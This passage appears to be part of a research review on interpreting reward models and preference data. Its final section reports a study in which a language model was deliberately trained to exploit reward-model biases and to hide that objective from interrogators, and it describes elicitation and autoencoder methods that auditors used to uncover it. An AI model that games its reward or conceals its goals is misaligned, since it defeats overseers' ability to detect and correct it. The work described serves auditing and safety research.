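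The swap also doesn't make the data a more accurate record of what these users wanted. They preferred the unsafe replies, and the engineers replaced the users' judgement with a different one. There are good reasons for doing so, but inspection only showed the engineers where the votes were, and they decided for themselves that the votes were wrong.

LMArena's votes also rank commercial chatbots, and the same 1,000 swaps changed the rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

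### Weights for individual annotators

Giving each feature a single weight assumes that everyone cares about it equally. Community Alignment records who gave each answer, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much the weights vary between people. Annotators differed most over the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. The average weight for this feature was −0.37, and the standard deviation across annotators was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. For someone with the average weight, increasing the feature by one standard deviation lowers a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 41%. Someone whose weight is one standard deviation above the average is close to indifferent, and the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

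They fitted a shared model to annotators with few answers. For each remaining annotator, they used between 1 and 16 conversations to adjust only the weight on paragraphs. This improved predictions on that person's other conversations by up to 1.1%, a small gain, but one that required changing a single weight using few answers. With few conversations, choosing those in which the replies differed most on paragraphs worked better than choosing at random. Here a readout did show which judgements would be most useful, although an information-gain learner with uncertainty about this one weight would probably have chosen similar pairs.

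Black-box methods may improve predictions more, but the named feature lets a developer personalise the layout of replies without also tailoring their politics. Tailoring the politics could trap users in an echo chamber.

### A small reward model from sparse features

WIMHF uses sparse features to describe comparisons, while *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them to score replies. SparseRM takes a language model's activations at the end of a reply and runs them through an existing sparse autoencoder. It selects 128 features that are active more often in preferred replies and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. SparseRM measures how far the reply's activations point in each of these 256 directions, and a small network turns the measurements into a score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*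 (2025) builds sparse features into the reward model itself.

Only the small network needs training, so SparseRM has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as the usual reward models. With about 1,000 labelled examples for each task, it matched or beat most of them at choosing between replies on tests of safety and truthfulness. Liu and colleagues also tried other inputs to the small network, with these accuracies in per cent:

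| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| All the original activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones in accuracy, so most of the accuracy comes from information spread throughout the language model's activations, and choosing meaningful features adds only a little. The original activations did at least as well without any autoencoder.

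The selected directions did do better when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a language model. The resulting language models scored 79.9, 60.4 and 65.2 on the three tests, compared with 78.7, 59.5 and 64.9 with the original activations. Liu and colleagues attribute this to sparse features working better on text unlike the training data. The differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars.

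SparseRM is also hard to interpret. Among the ten most prominent features for truthfulness, four had names that Liu and colleagues connect with judging whether a statement is correct, including "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". But an engineer can't read off a weight for each name, because a reply has some value along all 256 directions and the network can combine them in complicated ways. The feature activations would be easier to read, since most are zero, but they gave less accurate scores.

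### What preference training amplifies

Sparse features can also help researchers study what a policy learns from comparisons. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues froze two small Gemma language models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and attached an adapter to one layer of each. For every token, the adapter can amplify or suppress the features of an existing sparse autoencoder. The training method, like DPO, learns directly from comparisons. Because the researchers trained only the adapter, the policy could learn only by amplifying or suppressing named features.

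A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. Alignment features concerned ethics, safety and honesty, while style features concerned formatting, lists and punctuation. Training raised the style features' share of the active features by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, and lowered the alignment features' share by 44% and 54%.

A feature can be active without doing much, so Ferrao and colleagues also intervened. They switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model fits the comparisons better:

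| Changes switched off | Loss, smaller model | Loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. This fits WIMHF's finding that people often reward formatting. But the comparisons in Ferrao's experiment came from a version of the UltraFeedback dataset that ArmoRM had annotated, so the preference for style may come from ArmoRM rather than from people.

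The trained models also wrote very poorly. In a standard comparison of chatbots, the larger model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school maths problems fell from 76% to zero. After ordinary preference training, the same model scored 78% on the maths problems. The adapter evidently fit the comparisons in a different way, so its reliance on style is only weak evidence that ordinary training relies on style to the same degree. The sorting of features was also imperfect, since the language model and human annotators agreed only moderately.

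Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features. Truthfulness scores rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger one, but the larger model's win rate recovered only to 5.6%. The smaller model got even worse at maths, perhaps because its "style" features also have other functions.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

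A feature can be more common in highly rewarded text without its name describing what made the text good, as Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems from reinforcement learning runs, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on a language model's activations for those attempts, and picked out the features that distinguished the two groups.

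On those features, the groups separated cleanly. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly distinct, was 0.79. Someone might have announced that the autoencoder had found the features of good reasoning. Nagilla and colleagues ran a series of controls instead:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Use all the features, without selecting any | Silhouette 0.005 |
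| Classify the raw text by its words and phrases | AUC 0.84 |
| Do the same without digits or answer formatting | AUC 0.83 |
| Use only length, finished reasoning and a boxed answer | AUC 0.70 ± 0.20 |
| Use an autoencoder trained on ordinary text | Silhouette 0.012 |

The first control exposes a selection effect. Picking the features that best separate 2,000 texts and then measuring the separation on the same texts is bound to give a good score. The text classifier doesn't use the language model's activations, yet it also separates the groups, scoring 0.75 on held-out texts, so the activations may add little to what is visible in the text. The simple cues suggest what the visible differences are. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward attempts and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the typical high-reward attempt was more than twice as long. The last control shows that not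 every autoencoder would find this separation, since one trained on ordinary text scored only 0.02 even after the researchers selected its 50 most discriminating features.

The results from Nagilla and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the features mostly track whether an attempt is complete. The score for the three simple cues is very uncertain. Removing digits and answer formatting barely affected the text classifier, so other differences in wording must matter too, and some of those could reflect better reasoning. The experiments were also small and each was run only once, and the rewards came from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, not from people's choices.

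The objection still applies to features that researchers select by comparing chosen and rejected replies. SparseRM selects its features this way, so a classifier given only the text would be a useful control, alongside the random directions. WIMHF checks its descriptions on separate pairs and controls for length, but a feature that seems to reflect a preference for direct answers might still reflect formatting, or a rival reply that was cut off. Researchers can test for this by comparing pairs that match on the simpler property and checking whether the effect remains. Movva and colleagues did this once, after finding that LMArena users disliked replies that avoided sexual content, which might only have been another sign of their dislike of refusals. The researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the dataset, and the effect didn't change.

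## Taking apart the reward model of a language model

WIMHF can show what a reward model could learn from a set of comparisons, but a developer who has already trained one needs to know what that particular model rewards. In April 2026, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf released *reward-lens*, a software library for examining the internals of reward models, and tried it on two models with 8 billion parameters each. One was ArmoRM, the model with 19 named ratings, and the other was a model from the developer Skywork that produces the usual single score.

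### Splitting a score into parts

Such a model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each of its 32 layers has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to the token's list. After the last layer, Skywork's model multiplies each number in the list for the reply's final token by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the score.

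Since the final list is a sum, the score is a sum too:

score = w·(starting list) + w·(attention 1) + w·(MLP 1) + … + w·(attention 32) + w·(MLP 32) + constant

Here w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply each pair of numbers and add up the results". The table shows an invented two-layer network and its scores for two replies.

| Component | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Difference | Running total of the difference |
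|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| MLP 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Attention 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| MLP 2 | 2.7 | 0.3 | +2.4 | 3.0 |
| Score | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | |

Component attribution is the "difference" column, where MLP 2 accounts for most of the preferred reply's lead. The reward lens is the running total after each layer. This total is 0 after layer 1 and 3.0 after layer 2, so the preference in this network arises in the second layer.

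The split is slightly less exact in a real model because, before calculating the score, the model rescales the final list by an amount that depends on the text. Nadaf leaves this step out of the sum and calls the result a small inconsistency. ArmoRM needs a bigger approximation because its gate changes the weights on the 19 ratings for every prompt. It therefore has no fixed w, and the library uses the average of the 19 directions instead.

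Activation patching intervenes on the model by running it on the preferred reply and replacing one component's output with the output that component produced for the rejected reply. The later layers then continue from the replaced output. If the score falls, the preference depended on that component. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair of replies on one high-end graphics processor, while patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes.

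### Where the preference forms

Nadaf ran the lens on about 695 pairs from RewardBench for each model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The table gives the depth at which the running total first reached half its final value, where 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end. The figures after the ± are standard deviations across pairs.

| Property | Skywork | ArmoRM |
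|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

Skywork's preferences form late for every property, while ArmoRM's form earlier and less predictably. Nadaf sees this difference as a sign of ArmoRM's many-part design. It could also come partly from the averaging, since the lens follows a direction that ArmoRM doesn't use to score any particular reply.

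In both models, attribution ranked the last MLP among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In Skywork, the last three MLPs seemed to hold most of the reward signal.

### Attribution against intervention

The patching results contradicted this. Nadaf ranked the 64 components by attribution and by the effect of patching them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

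| Property | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For the Skywork helpfulness pair, attribution gave the last MLP 5.60 points and the one before it 1.90, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest effects came from patching the first layer's MLP (30.31 points), the second layer's MLP (11.53) and the first layer's attention (6.09), none of which stood out in the attribution.

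Nadaf attributes this to the network having spare routes to the same result. For example, a toy network could have three components: a reader, a main component and a backup. The reader outputs 1 if a reply answers the question and 0 if it doesn't, but adds nothing to the score directly. The main component adds 4 points if the reader outputs 1. The backup adds 4 times the reader's output, minus whatever the main component has already added. The preferred reply answers the question, so it gets 4 points from the main component and 0 from the backup, for a score of 4. The rejected reply doesn't answer it and scores 0.

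| Component | Attribution | Score after patching | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Main | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 4 | 0 |

When the program replaces the main component's output with 0, the backup supplies the missing 4 points and the score doesn't change. When it replaces the reader's signal, neither of the other two components adds any points. The correlation between the two tools' rankings is −0.5 even though both tools work correctly, because attribution measures how many points each component added, while patching measures how much the score changes when a component's output is replaced.

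An engineer who patched one component at a time would also conclude that the main component and the backup don't matter, even though patching both together brings the score down to 0. A real model with 64 components has 2,016 pairs of components, and patching them all for one pair of replies would take about 16 hours at Nadaf's speed.

### How strong is the negative result?

The toy network proves that attribution and intervention can disagree, but how much they disagree in real reward models is much less certain. The evidence comes from one preprint by one author, who tested two Llama-based models of the same size. As Nadaf acknowledges, the comparison with patching used only one pair of replies per property, so each mean in the table comes from three pairs, not 695. The paper's text reports three negative correlations and two significant ones, but its table shows four negative and three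 significant. Only the Skywork helpfulness result would remain significant after correcting for six tests.

A backup also can't explain the most striking number. Only the rescaling step and the score come after the last MLP, so no later component could have compensated for patching it. Apart from the effect of rescaling, replacing its output at the final token with the rejected reply's should have removed roughly the 5.60 points attributed to it.

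The cause may instead be the patching procedure. The two replies usually differ in length, so the program copies outputs by position, from the start to the end of the shorter one. If the rejected reply is shorter, the final token of the preferred reply keeps its own outputs. The score depends only on that token, so patching the last MLP would do nothing. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the replies.

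Copying by position could also exaggerate the importance of the first layer. The 57th token might be "wool" in one reply and "the" in the other, and the early layers mostly represent which words are present. The effect of 30.31 points is nearly five times the average helpfulness gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected replies. The patch therefore did more than turn a good reply into a bad one, and probably gave the later layers a mixture of two texts. The library has a check for unrealistic states like this, but the paper reports no results from it. A better test would use many pairs of replies of the same length that differ in only a few words.

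### From components to properties

An engineer can't work out what to ask people next from even a correct attribution to "MLP 32". That requires a readout about properties of the reply. Nadaf looked for activation directions that represent six concepts by averaging the difference in activations between examples with and without each concept. The more closely a direction lines up with the reward weights, the more the score should rise when the concept is present.

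In Skywork, all six directions aligned with the reward to some extent. Agreement scored highest at 0.340 (1 would be a perfect match), confidence scored 0.261, and hedging scored 0.245. But confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so an engineer can't conclude from these scores that the model rewards both. The examples for each concept may have differed in something else that the model rewards.

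Nadaf also tested the concepts by adding each direction to the activations in different amounts. Skywork's score rose in a nearly straight line, which the paper treats as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a direction. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the library, by default, adds the direction after the last layer, where only the rescaling and the weighted sum remain, and a weighted sum always produces a straight line. For all six concepts, the slope is between 2.8 and 3 times the alignment, so the intervention repeats the first measurement on a different scale.

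The library's behavioural tests, which score two versions of the same reply, produced different results. Skywork scored confident wording lower and flattery much lower. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards agreement on substance but penalises empty praise, which would reconcile the flattery result with the agreement direction. That is possible, but the tests used two pairs of replies for each property, and Nadaf recommends at least 30.

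Other researchers have looked for properties inside reward models with sparse autoencoders. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies models that reverse a preference after a change that shouldn't matter. In one example, a model prefers the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence until the researchers add a warning to that answer, saying it may be harmful or misleading, and a reassurance to the wrong answer. Sparse features separated such altered pairs from ordinary ones much better than the raw activations did. Suppressing the features that the alterations activated, or learning a correction from the features, restored many of the original preferences without retraining. (People might also mark down an answer that calls itself misleading, so this example may not be entirely the model's mistake.)

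### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Researchers can also study a reward model without examining its internals, by having it score many replies. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten reward models, including the two that Nadaf later studied. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2.

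Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored words differently. The one based on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

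To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million choices that 12,515 visitors to a website had made between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. If you pick two items at random, a typical reward model and the visitors put them in the same order about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two reward models agree with each other about 78% of the time. In rankings of more than 7,000 items, the visitors put "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. The visitors put "Black people" about 200th, and its average rank among the models was 6,591st.

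The visitors were volunteers and don't represent the public, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. Christian and colleagues suggest that such groups appear in preference data mostly in offensive replies, which annotators reject, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. This resembles the sustainability problem in WIMHF and may have a similar remedy, which is to add comparisons in which a good reply mentions the group.

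Scoring replies directly avoids the dispute between attribution and intervention, because the scores are what a policy learns from. But it doesn't explain how the network computes them. One-word answers are also unlike the replies that reward models normally score, and there are too many longer replies to score them all. Christian and colleagues used an automated search for longer replies and found that the Gemma model gave "LIFE" with some formatting marks a score of 9.4, about twice the score of its best single token. That suggests part of the score depends on formatting.

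### Values from before the comparisons

The love-and-freedom result could have been a quirk of two models. In the 2025 study, the base model (the language model from which developers build a reward model) explained little once the researchers accounted for each reward model's rank on RewardBench. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested the base model's influence properly. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency words, which concern individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends").

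Across the ten reward models, those based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those based on Gemma did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The difference was moderate. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so communion words were more common in both groups.

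The same difference was already present in the base models, before anyone had trained them on preferences. Llama was more likely than Gemma to answer with agency words, and Gemma with communion words. To find the words that best distinguish the two, the researchers scored each one by

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is its probability as Gemma's answer and q its probability as Llama's. A word that rises from 10% to 30% scores 0.22. A junk token that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio, but scores only 0.000003, because neither model would ever say it. By this measure, "Freedom" was the word most characteristic of Llama, and "Love" was the word most characteristic of Gemma. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

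Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two models was widest early in training, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together. That wasn't enough for Qwen, a third family of models, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma. Another developer's pair of models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

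This is the polite-or-helpful problem in a real system. The reward models learned from the same human answers, so those answers can't explain the difference between them. Where the comparisons contained little information about freedom and love, each reward model kept its base model's leaning. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind was an expensive way to correct this. The experiments covered only one pair of values.

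The leaning a reward model inherits from its base model also affects how a learner should measure its uncertainty. Reward models trained from the same Llama model would probably share its leaning and agree with each other, like the networks that all learned the corner rule, while one trained from Llama and one trained from Gemma would disagree. An engineer could collect the replies on which those two disagree most and ask people to choose between them, which might correct both models with far fewer than 100,000 answers. Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

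### Has a readout chosen the next comparison?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have used a readout from inside a language model's reward model to choose which comparisons people judge next, and then measured the result against ordinary active learning. Several experiments have done parts of this.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a reward model's internal features to choose which existing labels to discard. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons about safety, and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations. They looked for features whose activity differed between chosen and rejected replies, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as clearly related to safety. They then scored each comparison by how much safer the chosen reply looked on those features. They discarded the lowest-scoring comparisons,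 trained new reward models, and compared them with models trained after discarding comparisons at random or by the reward model's own scores.

They report that this improved the models' safety scores on RewardBench, though the original models already scored 92.3% and 94.9%, which left little room for improvement. Flipping the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons sharply reduced safety while barely affecting ordinary chat. The features therefore identify comparisons that matter for safety, but their names may be misleading. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet the feature was more active in the chosen, supposedly safer replies. It may respond to any mention of harm, including in a refusal.

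*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) also looks for bad labels. An influence function estimates how much each training example pushed the model towards or away from the right answers on a small trusted set. The method detected labels that the researchers had deliberately flipped to favour long or flattering replies, and it outperformed every alternative they tried. They also studied whether it could help annotators label better. *RewardExplainer* (2026) learns to explain a reward model's preferences, uses the explanations to find biases, and creates new training examples to correct them. Neither method chooses which comparison a person should judge next. Laguna and colleagues did choose which human-style judgements to collect, but these were labels for named concepts, on pairs of replies already in the dataset.

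Ordinary active learning already uses the network's internal activations. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applied classical experimental design, the kind of approach taught in the Stanford course, to the activations of the final layer and found that it performed well and reliably across several datasets and base models. Nadaf splits these same activations into parts. To improve on this method, a human-readable readout would have to lead to comparisons that the method misses, such as ones that the pool doesn't contain.

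Zhao and Jun's experiment is a useful template for such a trial, except for its choice of judges. They trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model, 50 comparisons at a time, and used two other reward models, both based on Llama, to judge how well it picked the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. That is reasonable for comparing selection methods that all start from Gemma. But if a readout led to questions that corrected Gemma's leaning towards communion, Llama-based reward models would score the result according to Llama's leaning towards agency. A trial of the complete loop would need to test the result against new human choices.

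The system would also have to decide whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that how informative an answer is depends on the annotator as well as the pair being compared, because some people answer more consistently than others. On a question about freedom and love, people may also disagree because they hold different values, and treating the minority's answers as careless would train the reward model incorrectly.

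## Searching a language model for a hidden objective

A policy trained on a biased reward model can learn the biases one at a time. It can also learn a general tendency to produce whatever reward models score highly, whether or not people want it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately built a language model with this general tendency, and four teams investigated it.

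### Planting the objective

The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how it acquired the objective in two stages. The researchers first trained it on text that included made-up documents about a fictional paper from the University of Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, ranging from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to replies that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then used example replies and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

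An auditor who sees the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe has found one symptom. To succeed, the auditor has to discover that dozens of odd behaviors all come from the model exploiting what it has learned about errors in reward models.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, found good evidence that the habits come from a general objective rather than being 47 separate ones. They repeated the training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. As part of this, they used DPO to train the model on pairs of replies, one using many of the listed biases and the other few. They left five biases out of the pairs, so those appeared only in the documents, but the model began to exploit them anyway. Separate habits would not have spread to biases that no training pair rewarded.

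Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model to hide its objective. An automated interrogator tried to get the model to reveal it, and further DPO training favoured the replies that didn't. Before this training, the model readily attributed its habits to reward models and cited the Oxford study. Afterwards it almost never revealed the objective, even when the interrogator had already been told what it was. The model still exploited the biases as often as before, so its answers about itself were now useless as evidence of its behaviour.

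### Getting around the concealment

Marks and colleagues tried two ways around the concealment that don't require access to the model's internals. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In the other, it continues an unfinished passage about "the assistant" written in the third person. The first revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and the second in 11.4%. Both almost always failed on the Llama version.

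Sparse autoencoders worked in earlier audits of the Haiku model, but only under favourable conditions. When Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with automated agents, the agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model. They failed with one trained on text that didn't include the fictional paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. Such a search would be little use for finding an objective that no document describes.

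Sheshadri and colleagues had a more encouraging result with an autoencoder trained on ordinary text. One of its features became active when the Llama model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film, used unnecessary decimals or processed the documents about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical content. An auditor who named the feature from those technical examples would have had no reason to connect it with reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an audit, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

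### Turning an activation into a description

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a paragraph of text. Its two modules both start as copies of the language model under study.

1. The verbaliser receives an activation from one layer of the model. The program inserts it in place of a single token in a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and the verbaliser writes a few short passages.
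2. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to rebuild the original activation from it.
3. Training compares the two activations. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

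A reconstructor that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read texts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both modules on these guesses. This training alone brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

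### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

Nothing in this training checks whether a description is true. In a toy example, activations are pairs of numbers and there are only two texts. One pair of modules describes the texts honestly, while the other has swapped the two descriptions:

| Text | Activation | Honest description | Swapped description | Rebuilt activation, both cases |
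|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhounds | (1, 0) | "about dogs" | "about baking" | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Sourdough | (0, 1) | "about baking" | "about dogs" | (0.1, 0.9) |

The mean activation is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each text's activation. Both pairs of modules have a squared error of 0.02, so both explain 1 − 0.02/0.5 = 96% of the variance. The swapped pair does equally well because its reconstructor has learned to map "about baking" to the activation for the greyhound text.

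*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) created something close to this in a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training an autoencoder that started from deliberately bad guesses written by Claude, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. It rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal autoencoder, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the normal one, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. The paper uses "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody knows what the model was really computing. The descriptions seem to get most of their meaning from the initial guesses, much as the Llama and Gemma reward models kept leanings from before their training on comparisons.

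The autoencoders for Claude look better. A substantial share of their claims about the text were false, but that share stayed roughly flat during training, and their descriptions became more informative on several tests. Some of the gains were small. On one classification test, the score of the version for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of its ability on that test after the initial guesses.

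Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for a secret code between the two modules. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This counts against a code hidden in the exact wording, but the swapped modules in the table would also pass this test, because a paraphrase of "about baking" would still decode to greyhounds.

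Editing a description is a stronger test. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the descriptions mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. If the descriptions used a swapped code, the edit would not have produced the animal the researchers typed in.

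Invented details remain common. In the rabbit example, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Reconstruction can reward such inventions. If a passage concerns Korean historical records, naming a king who isn't in it still helps the reconstructor identify the subject as Korean history. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on the right subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than names and quotations, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They tested these rules only on claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the rules also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

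### The audit without the training data

They then used the method on the Haiku model with the planted objective. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original experiment. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. A run counted as a success if the final report established that the model knew its habits were documented reward-model biases.

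In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions for each part of the reply, and found some that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, puts the success rate at 12 to 15% when the agent had no access to the training data. With other tools it was under 3%.

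Most attempts failed, but an auditor can run the agent more than once. If each run has a 12 to 15% chance of success, ten independent runs would have a 72 to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report, compared with at most 26% at the lower rate. The auditor would still have to recognise one or two correct reports among eight or nine wrong ones.

Several features of the test favoured the method. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network because earlier work on the same model had found a relevant feature there. Descriptions of activations from two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read, and training another autoencoder for each layer takes a lot of compute. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rules to credit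 evidence from the model's internals, because they had found that the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

The source of the winning phrases is also uncertain. The text used to train the autoencoder didn't include the fictional paper, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the Haiku model and so had already learned about it. When it wrote "reward model biases", the phrase may have come from that earlier training instead of the activation. An auditor could check by giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and counting how often the phrase still appeared. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the hidden objective, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a particular reply depended on.

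Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the made-up documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The autoencoder added nothing in this case. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be, and the autoencoder did help them. An auditor who has the data should probably search it first.

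### From a finding to a repair

An engineer who finds the root cause still doesn't know which human comparisons to collect. The planted objective affected dozens of behaviours, and each might need its own comparisons. The natural language autoencoder helped the agents connect a behaviour to its cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

An auditor studying a habit could first check whether the reward model has the suspected bias, since a policy can learn something false about its reward model, and the Oxford paper was fiction. For the chocolate habit, the auditor would score matched recipes that differ only in whether they contain chocolate. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* describes a way to automate such checks, in which an AI system proposes possible flaws and tests whether the reward model actually favours them. In *One Bias After Another*,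 Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, and they propose a simple correction that engineers can apply after training.

If the reward model prefers chocolate, the engineer could ask people to compare those matched recipes and add their answers to the preference data. Both models would then need retraining, because correcting the reward model doesn't change a policy that has already learned from it. If the reward model has no such bias, more comparisons would be wasted, and the engineer would do better to address the documents that taught the policy about the bias.

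The final test should include biases that played no part in the repair. A policy that stops adding chocolate might have learned only an exception for chocolate and still act on every other bias on the Oxford list. The five biases that Sheshadri and colleagues held out would suit this test.

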